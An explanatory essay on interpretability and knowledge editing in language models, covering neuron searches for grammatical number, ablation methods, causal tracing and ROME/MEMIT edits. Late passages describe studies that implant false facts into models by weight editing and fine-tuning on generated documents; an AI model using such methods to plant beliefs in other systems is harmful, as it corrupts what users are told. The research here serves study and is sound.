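Lasri and colleagues repeated the two steps until no linear classifier could recover number, then tested whether BERT still chose the verb that agreed with the subject. If its choices get worse, BERT was relying on what they removed. They found that BERT does rely on such directions, and that the ones for nouns are separate from the ones for verbs. They used the uncased version of BERT and the neuron search used the cased version, so the two results aren't about exactly the same network. But in both, how BERT represents number depends on the kind of word.

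A missing noun doesn't always lead to dozens of neurons. For subject-verb agreement with a missing noun, as in "The woman cleans every public park", Niu and colleagues list only one or two neurons for BERT, and these also appear in the noun lists for determiner agreement. The length of a list also depends on how they drew it up, since their manual test shaped every list. They leave the differences between the lists to future work.

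In the other two models, some neurons are listed for both singular and plural forms. Neuron 5279 in layer 30 of LLaMA-2 is on the lists for singular nouns and singular pronouns, but also on lists for plural verbs. It may favour words without a final "-s" rather than singular words, because English singular nouns and plural verbs usually have no "-s" ("the dog", "they run"), and "themselves" ends in "-s" while "himself" doesn't. This would also explain why the neuron is missing from the two lists for irregular singular nouns, since "mouse" and "mice" don't differ in this way. This is a guess from the lists, and it doesn't explain why the neuron is listed for "himself" but not for "herself".

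Neuron 1871 in layer 7 of GPT-2 has no obvious explanation of this kind. It is on the plural lists when the noun directly follows the determiner, and on the singular lists when an adjective comes between them.

GPT-2 does better on subject-verb agreement. Much the same neurons recur in simple sentences ("Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald"), sentences with irregular nouns ("This goose isn't bothering Edward"), and sentences with a distractor, a second noun that differs in number from the subject ("A sketch of lights doesn't appear"). A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "don't" in the last example, so neurons that matter for all three kinds of sentence are unlikely to reflect only which words are next to each other. This is the best evidence outside BERT that the search finds something general about agreement, although the paper gives none of the three localisation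 measures for these sets. Within determiner agreement, neuron 1693 in layer 10 is similarly stable and appears on all four of GPT-2's plural lists.

### Do grammar and facts sit in the same layers?

Two 2019 studies, one by Jawahar and colleagues and one by Tenney and colleagues, located syntax in lower layers of BERT than meaning. Dai and colleagues found their neurons for facts mostly in the topmost layers and took this to be consistent with the earlier studies. Niu and colleagues then found the neurons for grammatical agreement in the topmost layers too. Of the 37 neurons the search returned for missing determiners, 31 are in the top three of BERT's twelve layers. Niu and colleagues call this a refutation of the earlier view and suggest that one mechanism handles both kinds of information.

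The neurons found in BERT are indeed late in the network, but the search could hardly have come out differently. Dai and colleagues examine only the MLP neurons at the position of the missing word. In "Carl cures ___ horses", the number of the noun is at first available only at the position of "horses", and attention has to bring it to the blank before any neuron there can respond to it. The search would miss a neuron at "horses" that recognises the plural, however important it was. It finds only neurons that help to produce the answer at the blank, and these will tend to be late in the network for any task.

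The results of Lasri and colleagues fit this reading. They found that BERT moves information about number from the noun to the verb between its third and eighth layers, mostly by way of other words in the sentence. The two number neurons are in the tenth and eleventh layers, also counting from one. If determiners work like verbs here, BERT has already passed on the noun's number before the layers that contain these neurons. The older claim about syntax concerned where a model works out the structure of a sentence, so the position of the neurons that favour "those" over "that" doesn't contradict it.

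The same limit applies to the finding that facts are in the top layers, which is a result only about BERT and this search. Meng and colleagues looked at every position in the prompt and placed factual recall in the middle layers of GPT models. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* found that recall of facts about a person or place in Qwen2.5-7B often depends on a few neurons in early layers.

For grammar, too, the pattern doesn't hold in every model. Of the 30 neurons that Niu and colleagues list for GPT-2 on the simplest determiner set, 21 are in layer 0, the lowest layer. In LLaMA-2, most of the listed neurons are in the last two of 32 layers, but the plural list for the same set includes one neuron each in layers 2, 5 and 15. The paper compares the layers of grammar neurons and fact neurons only for BERT.

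Even where grammar and facts involve the same layers, they may involve different neurons within them. Finding the same neurons for both would be more informative, and some are shared in GPT-2. Of the five neurons listed for "himself", three (1611, 2044 and 2910 in layer 11) also rank among the top neurons for most of the factual prompts in *Darkness Visible*.

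## What changes when the number neurons are switched off?

Switching off BERT's plural neuron makes plural determiners less probable and most singular ones more probable, but BERT still picks the right determiner in the great majority of cases. Niu and colleagues set the neuron's activation to zero and compared word probabilities before and after, then did the same with the singular neuron.

### Which words become more or less probable

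The search had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those". For the suppression test, Niu and colleagues added twenty other words that can stand before a noun. Some require a plural noun ("two", "several"), some a singular one ("a", "every"), and some allow either ("the", "my"). Five are adjectives, such as "single" and "scattered". *Knowledge Neuron Suppression*, a class exercise on the plural neuron, uses the sentence "Raymond is selling ___ sketches". Students record the probability of "a" in the blank before and after setting neuron 1094 in layer 9 to zero.

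Switching off the plural neuron made all the plural determiners significantly less probable. Most singular words became more probable, and most words that go with both singular and plural nouns changed little. The effect extended to words that the search had not used, including "two", "several" and "every". We would expect roughly this pattern from damage to a rule of number agreement.

Probabilities add up to 1, so when plural words lose probability, other words must gain it. But this alone can't explain the rise in singular words. If the lost probability had spread evenly over the remaining words, "the" would have risen by the same factor as "this". The plural neuron therefore seems to make singular words less likely when it is active, as well as making plural words more likely.

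Suppressing the singular neuron had the opposite but weaker effect on most words. Niu and colleagues suspect that BERT can identify plurals more easily because its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, often separates off the plural ending. However, they found changes of similar size in the sets with irregular nouns, such as "oases", which counts against their explanation because these nouns have no regular ending to separate.

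The GPT-2 experiment tested subject-verb agreement. Suppressing the singular neurons made singular verbs less probable but barely changed the probability of plural verbs. Suppressing the plural neurons again had the larger effect.

### How large the changes are

The published percentages are easy to misread, because Niu and colleagues divide the change in probability by the smaller of the two probabilities:

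$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{\min(p_{\text{after}},\ p_{\text{before}})}$$

When a probability rises, the measure divides the change by the original value, which is the smaller one, so the result is an ordinary percentage. When a probability falls, it divides by the new value, so the result can drop below −100%. For example, if the probability of "those" falls from 0.258 to 0.100, the change of −0.158 divided by 0.100 gives −158%. The ordinary percentage fall is 0.158/0.258, or about 61%. The measure has the advantage of treating rises and falls alike, so a doubling is +100% and a halving is −100%.

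The conference poster by Niu and colleagues gives figures for the four demonstratives. The directions of change show that these figures are for the plural neuron.

| Determiner | Published change | Probability after ÷ before | Ordinary change |
|---|---|---|---|
| these | −124% | 0.45 | −55% |
| those | −158% | 0.39 | −61% |
| this | +316% | 4.16 | +316% |
| that | +208% | 3.08 | +208% |

These are large effects for a single neuron. When Dai and colleagues suppressed about four neurons at a time, the average fall for a fact was 29%. By this measure, the plural neuron matters more for "these" and "those" than a typical set of knowledge neurons does for its fact.

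### A rule of grammar or a matter of frequency?

Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" significantly less probable, although the word doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). Because of its meaning, "scattered" appears more often with plural nouns, and Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron is sensitive to which words tend to occur together. They report smaller effects of the same kind for "any", "all", "unified", "unique", "single" and "sole". Phrases such as "sole breadwinners" are rare but grammatical, so a neuron that held only the agreement rule should have no effect on "sole".

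Some words provide weaker evidence than others. Niu and colleagues tested 24 words at the 5% significance level, so about one would pass by chance even if the neuron did nothing. "Scattered" is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the case depends on the other words showing the same bias. "All" is a doubtful example because it does restrict the noun that follows. "All horses" and "all rice" are grammatical but "all horse" is not, so an effect on "all" could be an effect of grammar.

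If the singular neuron followed frequency, suppressing it should make "unique", "single" and "sole" less probable, since all three usually go with singular nouns. But Niu and colleagues name these three as the only exceptions to the pattern. The singular neuron thus affected determiners that require a singular noun but not adjectives that only tend to have one, which is closer to what the grammatical rule predicts.

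One signal could explain both the spread to "two" and "every", which looks like a rule, and the spread to "scattered", which looks like frequency. If the plural neuron signals that a plural noun follows the blank, it would help BERT predict both "two" and "scattered", because both are more common before plurals. Switching the neuron off would then lower the probability BERT gives both words. On this reading, the result is evidence against a neuron that stores only the agreement rule, but not against one that carries grammatical number.

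The neuron might also track meaning, in this case the idea of "more than one", since "scattered" goes with plurals because only a group or a mass can be scattered. Separating this explanation from frequency would require words that often occur with plurals for reasons unrelated to their meaning, and none of the 24 words clearly qualifies. Niu and colleagues settle on "token expression patterns", a description that covers both grammar and frequency.

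### Why the choice of word seldom changes

Suppression lowered BERT's accuracy on BLiMP from 100% to 94.8% in the set that contains "Carl cures those horses". In the other three sets with a missing determiner, the losses were smaller:

| Set | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner directly before the noun | 100% | 94.8% | −5.2 |
| Irregular nouns | 99.5% | 96.9% | −2.6 |
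| With an adjective | 97.1% | 94.4% | −2.7 |
| With an adjective and irregular nouns | 97.4% | 95.4% | −2.0 |

The figures for the demonstratives help explain why the probabilities shift so much while the choices mostly stay the same. The probability of "those" falls by a factor of 2.58 and that of "that" rises by a factor of 3.08, so the ratio of "those" to "that" falls by a factor of about 8. For "these" and "this", the factor is about 9. If "those" was 100 times as probable as "that" before suppression, it is still about 13 times as probable afterwards. Going by these averages, suppression reverses a choice only if BERT originally preferred the right word by less than about eight or nine to one.

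The accuracy figures combine singular and plural items, and the singular neuron has the weaker effect. If half the items in the first set are plural, then even if all the errors were among them, only about one plural item in ten changed. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons concentrate information about number but that the final choice depends on the rest of the model.

### The same method on facts

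Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Yao, Wang and colleagues to show that facts are also hard to change through a few neurons. *Editing Large Language Models* compares ten editing methods, including the neuron method of Dai and colleagues, on two larger models, T5-XL and GPT-J. It scores each method on reliability, generalisation and locality. Reliability is the share of edits after which the new answer becomes the model's top answer. Generalisation is the same share on rephrased prompts, and locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. The two test sets are ZsRE, which consists of questions, and CounterFact, which replaces true facts with false ones.

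| Test set | Model | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | T5-XL | 22.51% | 22.70% | 16.43% |
| ZsRE | GPT-J | 11.34% | 9.40% | 90.03% |
| CounterFact | T5-XL | 47.86% | 46.78% | 57.10% |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 1.66% | 1.38% | 58.28% |

Reliability and generalisation are almost equal in every row. This suggests that the edits fail mainly because they don't change the answer, rather than because the change only holds for one phrasing. The edits also often had side effects. For T5-XL on ZsRE, they altered about five in six unrelated answers. Such edits don't satisfy the first premise of the argument for storage, which requires a selective change. ROME, which changes a whole weight matrix, did far better on GPT-J, with a reliability above 99% on both test sets.

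We can't compare these percentages directly with the grammar results, because the models, data and criteria for success differ. The grammar test was easier in one respect, since the wrong determiner only had to become more probable than the right one, whereas an edit to a fact succeeds only if one particular new answer becomes more probable than every other word in the vocabulary. But the intervention on grammar was less direct, because setting a neuron to zero only removes its contribution. Yao and colleagues used the *knowledge neurons* reimplementation, which, as Meng and colleagues describe it, selects up to about ten neurons and adds scaled word vectors to their outgoing weights, pushing the model towards the new answer.

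Dai and colleagues' own edits are a closer comparison because they also used BERT. They produced the intended new answer in 34.4% of cases, which is still well above the 2% to 5% for grammar, and T5-XL reached nearly half on CounterFact. On this evidence, grammar is "as editable as facts" only in the sense that intervening on a few neurons shifts the probabilities in both cases but usually fails to change the answer.

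### The weaker effect in LLaMA-2

Suppressing the neurons for subject-verb agreement had less effect in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2. Niu and colleagues attribute this to size, arguing that each neuron matters less in a model that has more of them. LLaMA-2 7B has about 350,000 MLP neurons, nearly ten times as many as BERT.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because single neurons can have a large effect in models at least as large. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They replaced the activations of one or two MLP neurons in each model with the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer. This removed between 53% and 57% of the models' preference for the right answer. A single neuron was enough in Llama-3-8B, a successor to LLaMA-2.

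The task and the intervention were different, so the result doesn't show that LLaMA-2 has an equally important neuron for agreement. But the search may have missed the neurons that matter most. For singular verbs, it had selected only one neuron, in LLaMA-2's last layer.

### Is zero a fair value?

Zero may be an unusual activation for a neuron, so the model's response to it may reveal little about normal processing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 2 and varies slightly with the input. Setting it to zero removes both the variation and a constant contribution that later layers may need for every sentence. Replacing the activation with its average would remove only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which sets the outputs of attention heads to zero, distinguishes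 the variation from the constant contribution and so treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the component.

The problem may be small for BERT, because Dai and colleagues' neurons had an average activation of −0.018 on random text, so zero was close to their normal value when the fact was absent. The results also suggest this, since general disruption would be unlikely to lower the probability of plural words, raise that of singular ones and leave that of "the" almost unchanged.

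How strong an intervention zero is depends on the neuron's normal values. Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on a sentence, $a'$ its activation on a partner sentence of the opposite kind, $m$ the midpoint between the two, and $v$ the value we force on the neuron. The dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its original value and the partner's, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For example, a hypothetical plural neuron might have an activation of 2.0 before "horses" and 0.2 before "horse". Setting it to zero is a dose of about −1.2, so the neuron behaves much as if the noun were singular. If the two activations were 2.0 and 1.6, setting it to zero would be a dose of −9, far outside the normal range.

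Niu and colleagues report attribution scores, not activations, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth. A simple alternative to setting the neuron to zero is to run the same sentence with "horse" in place of "horses", record the neuron's activation, and use that value. This would change the neuron's information about number while keeping its activation within the normal range.

### Does a small effect rule out storage?

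A model may also keep working because other components make up for the missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, partly compensating for the loss. Some late MLP layers that normally lowered the probability of the top answer also lowered it less. The total effect of removing a layer was often smaller than its direct contribution to the answer, so a small effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

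BERT has limited room for this kind of repair, since only two layers follow the plural neuron's layer and only one follows the singular neuron's. But other components could carry the same information in parallel. A search of the intact model might miss them, because a dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component until the main components are removed, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows. Removing the main components first makes it possible to measure which others then become more important. For the number neurons, that would mean suppressing 1094 and 2096 and repeating the search.

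Ahmad and colleagues doubt that the other components respond to the main neurons being switched off. They propose that some components always counteract the main neurons, in proportion to the signal those neurons send. Switching off the neurons removes both the signal and the counteraction, so the answer gets worse by less than expected. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 counteracted the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it.

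If backups elsewhere in BERT contain enough information about number to keep accuracy near 95%, the two neurons may store some of that information, but the rule isn't stored in them alone, which contradicts the neuron version of the thesis. If the weak effect instead comes from a loss of opposition, there may be no second copy, and the two neurons could matter more than we would infer from the accuracy figures.

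## Do rank-one weight edits change a rule, a fact or a phrase?

Rank-one edits change more than a phrase but less than what most people would call a fact, and the grammar edit that Niu and colleagues show doesn't change a rule. Setting neurons to zero seldom changed BERT's choice of word. ROME, which rewrites one weight matrix, almost always produces the intended answer, so we can ask what else in the model changes with it.

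### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using a method they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter records all of its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model usually no longer answers "Seattle".
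3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the vector from the clean run. The rest of the computation then continues from there.

If $P$ is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, the restored vector has an indirect effect of

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

A large value means that this one vector carries much of what the model needs to recover the answer.

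Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

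As a further check, they held the MLPs at their corrupted values while restoring vectors. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but holding attention at its corrupted values caused no such loss. This fitted their view that middle-layer MLPs recall the fact. They concluded that attention in higher layers then copies it to the end of the prompt.

### The traces for agreement

Niu and colleagues repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with the same settings and extended it to grammatical agreement. For facts, their averages again showed early MLPs and late attention, although the MLPs also had a weaker effect at the end of the prompt. Agreement between determiner and noun did not show this split. For subject-verb agreement, the order was closer to the reverse, with attention strongest around layer 25 and the MLPs strongest in layers 30 to 35.

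Niu and colleagues don't treat this as a difference between grammar and facts, because many traces of single facts also lack the split. Their example is a trace from Meng and colleagues' own paper in which the MLPs matter at both places. They fairly object to the idea that every fact follows the same two steps. But the averages do differ between facts and agreement, which counts somewhat against Niu and colleagues' suggestion that one mechanism handles both.

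The distance between the words may explain part of the difference. The determiner traces used sentences such as "Tracy praises those lucky ___", where only one word separates "those" from the blank, so a separate step that copies number information would be hard to see. A factual sentence about the Space Needle has more words between the subject and the answer. Tracing agreement across a longer gap, as in "The authors near the taxi drivers ___", would make the two cases easier to compare.

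### How ROME writes a new answer

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that maps a key $k$ to a value $Wk$, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key and value, but in ROME the key is the layer's whole hidden vector, so an edit doesn't depend on finding a few special neurons.

To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, Meng and colleagues take three steps.

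First, they compute the key $k_*$ for the subject, "Space Needle". They put short random texts in front of the name, record the hidden vector at its last token each time, and average the vectors.

Second, Meng and colleagues search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. They also try to keep the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" unchanged, so that the model still represents the subject as the same kind of thing.

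Third, they change the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$C$ records how the layer's keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. Using it reduces the change along directions that many other keys share. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, the new output. The change has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

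The formula also predicts what happens to every other subject. For any key $k$, the output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with the edited key, and it is 1 for the edited key itself. If it is 0.1 for another subject's key, the edit changes the MLP's output for that subject by only a tenth as much. ROME thus ties the new answer to a subject, and the edit affects other subjects only to the extent that their keys overlap with the edited one.

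On CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for this purpose, the method worked as they intended. The first two columns of the table give the share of cases in which GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer, and the last column gives the share in which it kept the right answer for a related subject.

| | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
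| After ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The second column shows that ROME changes more than one string of words. The edit also affects free text. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. For 50 such edits, fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with text from a constrained form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

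### "The authors" and "the pilots"

Niu and colleagues applied ROME to subject-verb agreement. They took the prompt "The authors near the taxi drivers", which GPT-2 XL continued with "are", and edited the model to continue with "is". They then changed the other words in the prompt:

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The authors near the taxi drivers | are | is |
| The authors near the dancers | are | is |
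| The pilots near the dancers | are | are |

The edit carried over to a new sentence about authors but not to one about pilots. Niu and colleagues infer that ROME changes associations between particular tokens, in this case between "the authors" and its verb.

The paper prints this as an example but gives no success rate for ROME on BLiMP, so we don't know how often a grammar edit succeeds, how often it spreads to other nouns, or whether it behaves differently with determiners.

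The carry-over to a new sentence is also weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so nothing after "The authors" can influence the vectors at "authors". The edited MLP therefore receives the same key in both sentences and returns the same new value. The second sentence shows only that later layers still use this value when the following words are different.

Factual editing values locality, which means that an edit leaves other subjects alone. The last column of the CounterFact results measures whether subjects that share the original answer keep it after the edit. "The pilots" is such a subject because it also takes "are". If the example were an item in CounterFact, the fact that "the pilots" keeps "are" would count in ROME's favor.

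Changing a rule, by contrast, should affect every subject it covers. If ROME had altered the place where GPT-2 XL stores "plural subjects take plural verbs", the verb for "pilots" should have changed too. But ROME does not search for such a place. It computes a key from one subject and ties a new output to that key, so the result is weak evidence about how the unedited model stores agreement. The model could hold a general rule elsewhere, and the edit could be creating an exception for one noun.

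The edit may also have changed something between a rule and a phrase, which is what the model stores about one word. If it made "authors" singular, the model should also produce "the authors has" and "the authors was". If only "are" changed to "is", the edit affected something much closer to a phrase. The published example doesn't test "has" or "was".

### Synonyms and reversals

For facts, Niu and colleagues went beyond single examples. Earlier tests of generalisation mostly reworded the relation and kept the subject and the answer the same. Yao and colleagues had already added a harder test, called portability. For example, if an edit moves someone's education from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should now say that the person studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods scored roughly 50% on such questions, compared with 90% on rewordings.

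Niu and colleagues proposed two further requirements. An edit should carry over to synonyms, and it should hold in reverse when a relation is one-to-one, as between countries and capitals. They built both tests from ParaRel.

For the synonym test, they turned 50 fields of work into occupations, so that "linguistics" became "linguist". They discarded items that didn't fit, such as "in the field of Balkans". After each edit to a person's field, they checked whether the model gave the new occupation a higher probability than the old one. The reversal test used ParaRel's two relations for capitals, one from city to country and the other from country to city.

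| Test | Items | Example of an edit | Example of a pass | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 568 | Anaxagoras works in the field of linguistics | "Anaxagoras is a": linguist above philosopher | 52.35% | 58.36% |
| Reversal, city to country | 234 | Ottawa is the capital of Italy | "The capital of Italy is": Ottawa above Rome | 23.71% | 33.40% |
| Reversal, country to city | 703 | The capital of Canada is Rome | "Rome is the capital of": Canada above Italy | 25.17% | 33.64% |

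The edits themselves succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases. (On their web page, Niu and colleagues label both reversal rows P36, ParaRel's code for the relation from country to city, but one of them is P1376, from city to country.)

They also give an example in which a synonym replaces the subject. After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommends a lawyer for "my toothache" but still recommends a dentist for "my tooth pain". This is unsurprising given ROME's formula, which takes the key from the last token of the edited expression, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" end differently. The 568 items don't measure this kind of failure, since they replace the answer with a related word and keep the person's name.

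### Are the two tests fair?

Neither test has an unedited baseline, though a model can pass an item without any edit. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer in 22.2% of cases before editing, and in 24.7% when the prompt was reworded. GPT-2 XL's two reversal scores, 23.71% and 25.17%, are almost the same. They could consist entirely of items that the model would have passed anyway, although CounterFact covers many relations besides capitals, so its baseline may not apply here.

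The way ROME works makes that more likely. To change Canada's capital to Rome, it attaches a new value to the key for "Canada". The test prompt, "Rome is the capital of", doesn't contain "Canada", so the edit could affect the answer only through overlap between the keys for "Rome" and "Canada".

The synonym scores probably do reflect an effect of the edit, even though a score of 52% is close to what a random choice between two occupations would give. If the unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the new occupation in 25% of cases, and no item went from a pass to a failure, the edits turned about 36% of the remaining items from failures into passes.

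But the synonym test also conflicts with ROME's objective. When ROME searches for the new value, its objective includes a term that penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Anaxagoras is a". The test then uses the same prompt and requires the predictions to change. A low score is therefore partly a result of that term, and a version of ROME without it might well do better. Niu and colleagues' appendix also mentions the prompt "Anaxagoras is a famous", which would reduce the conflict. It would also avoid a grammatical problem, because "is a" counts against any occupation that needs "an", such as "astronomer".

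To pass the reversal test, the model must assign a higher probability to "Canada" than to "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". But the edit inserted only the claim that Canada's capital is Rome. If a city can be the capital of only one country, Italy must now have a different capital or none. Someone who heard the claim might instead conclude that Rome is the capital of both countries, and would then have no reason to name Canada first. An ordinary locality test might even include "Rome is the capital of Italy" among the facts that the edit should leave unchanged. A more lenient test would check whether the probability of "Canada" had risen at all.

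*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for family relations. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but the edit doesn't determine which of their two original fathers that is.

### Do ordinarily trained models pass reversal?

Rank-one edits often don't change a fact in both directions. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences of the form "A is B" and found that the models generally couldn't produce A when asked about B. Models can usually name a famous capital from its country and the country from its capital because their training text contains both directions. Meng and colleagues list one-directional associations among the limitations of ROME, their rank-one editing method, and say that changing both directions takes two edits.

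Failing the reversal test therefore doesn't distinguish an edited fact from one learned in training. Niu and colleagues can reply that this makes their point more general. If knowing a fact requires knowing what plainly follows from it, neither editing a model nor training it on a single sentence gives it knowledge. But the argument is then about language models as a whole, and no longer supports a claim specific to MLP weights.

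In a more direct comparison, Dong and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once, and with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. They then asked the model about facts that follow logically from each edit. For example, if the US president changes, so does the first lady. After MEMIT, the model gave the edited fact in 99.8% of cases but got only 18.6% of the consequences right. After LoRA, the figures were 100% and 23.7%. Fine-tuning on the new fact hardly helped with the consequences, so the difficulty lies mainly in supplying one fact on its own.

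When Dong and colleagues used logical rules to generate each edit's consequences and edited those in as well, MEMIT's score rose to 58.7% and LoRA's to 65.7%. They also found that tests of this kind can fail a model even when its answer follows correctly from the edit and the other information it has stored. For example, a question about where a graduate studied may rely on the university being in one city when the model has stored another.

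### Negation, inference and free text

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspected that an edit changes only which word follows a name, not what the model treats as true. An edit that gives the actress Danielle Darrieux English as her mother tongue might simply link "Darrieux" to "English", whatever words come between them. They tested nine editors from the same family as MEMIT, though not ROME itself, by adding "not" to the prompt. They also edited models with the negated sentence and then asked the positive question.

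The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer ("English" in this example) after 2,000 edits with MEMIT. A model that had generalized correctly from the edits should score low in the last two columns.

| Data set | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
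| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four data sets. This claim is too strong for Wiki-CounterFact, where the edited models rarely gave the edited answer after "is not". The results in the last column are more consistent. Even on Wiki-CounterFact, models edited to learn that something is not the case asserted that it is more than 40% of the time.

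These results also lack an unedited baseline, so we don't know how often an unedited model that has learned that Darrieux spoke French would continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models misjudged negated statements before any editing. AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT designed to protect existing knowledge, improved this only slightly. Part of the failure may therefore be a general weakness with "not".

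In a second test, without negation, Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether a new fact, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", was true or false. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Llama-3-8B answered "true" in 64.6% of the cases they counted and Qwen2.5-7B in only 37.3%, although both models completed the original prompts with the new answer more than 90% of the time. In many cases, a model produced the new fact when completing a prompt but rejected it when asked whether it was true.

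In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model reasons from an implanted fact and whether it keeps the fact under pressure to reconsider. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the model tasks that depend on the fact indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. In other tests, they warned the model that someone had trained it on something false, or used a second model to argue against the claim over four turns.

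AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a fact or one of its consequences without producing a coherent whole. Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treat the claim as true worked much better, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge. However, the two methods received different material. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so Slocum and colleagues had to break a description of several paragraphs into separate statements, while the documents could present the claim in many settings. The comparison shows that changing a model's weights can make a false fact generalize widely, but it doesn't show that AlphaEdit failed because it edits MLPs.

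Even the fine-tuned models weren't fully consistent. One had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used the law in physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The evidence on inference after ROME edits is thin. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, report a performance gap of up to 24% between edited facts and facts that follow from them. But ROME did badly even on the edited facts, with at most 7.57% exact matches in three GPT-2 models, so there were few successful edits on which to test inference. Some of their rules also don't describe logical consequences. Under one, changing a woman's citizenship should change her husband's nationality.

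Tests that let a model write freely are also harder to pass than those that compare two probabilities. Liu and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which some editing methods did much worse when the model had to generate its whole answer unaided. *CRANE* (2026) studied models that take text and images as input and reason in writing before they answer. It found that edits can fail in the reasoning, and that the usual measures miss this because they never inspect the reasoning. *EngramEdit* (2026) found that methods with similar success on the edited prompts can differ in how well they produce the new fact under other wordings. Its own method stores new facts in separate embeddings that the model can look up at each step of its reasoning, and the advantage lasted through chains of four facts.

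### Editing a rule on purpose

The authors-and-pilots example changed one verb after one noun. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to change whole rules, in mathematics and physics rather than grammar. They wrote each of 200 rules in three forms. For example, one false rule changed the geometric mean from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. They wrote it as a formula, as a description in words ("the square root of the sum of the numbers"), and as a worked instance ($\sqrt{16+9}=5$).

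Before editing, they ran causal tracing on the MLPs of four models, with each form traced separately. The effects were strongest at the last token of the rule's name, as they had been for facts, but the layers differed:

| Model | Formula and description | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | layers 2–4 | layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | layers 3–5 | layers 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | layers 7–9 | layers 15–16 |

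Wang and colleagues concluded that no single layer holds a rule in all its forms, so they edited early layers to change the formula and description, and middle layers to change the instance. Compared with the strongest existing method, this approach raised their measure of consistency across the three forms by an average of 50 percentage points, and correct application to numerical instances by 14 points.

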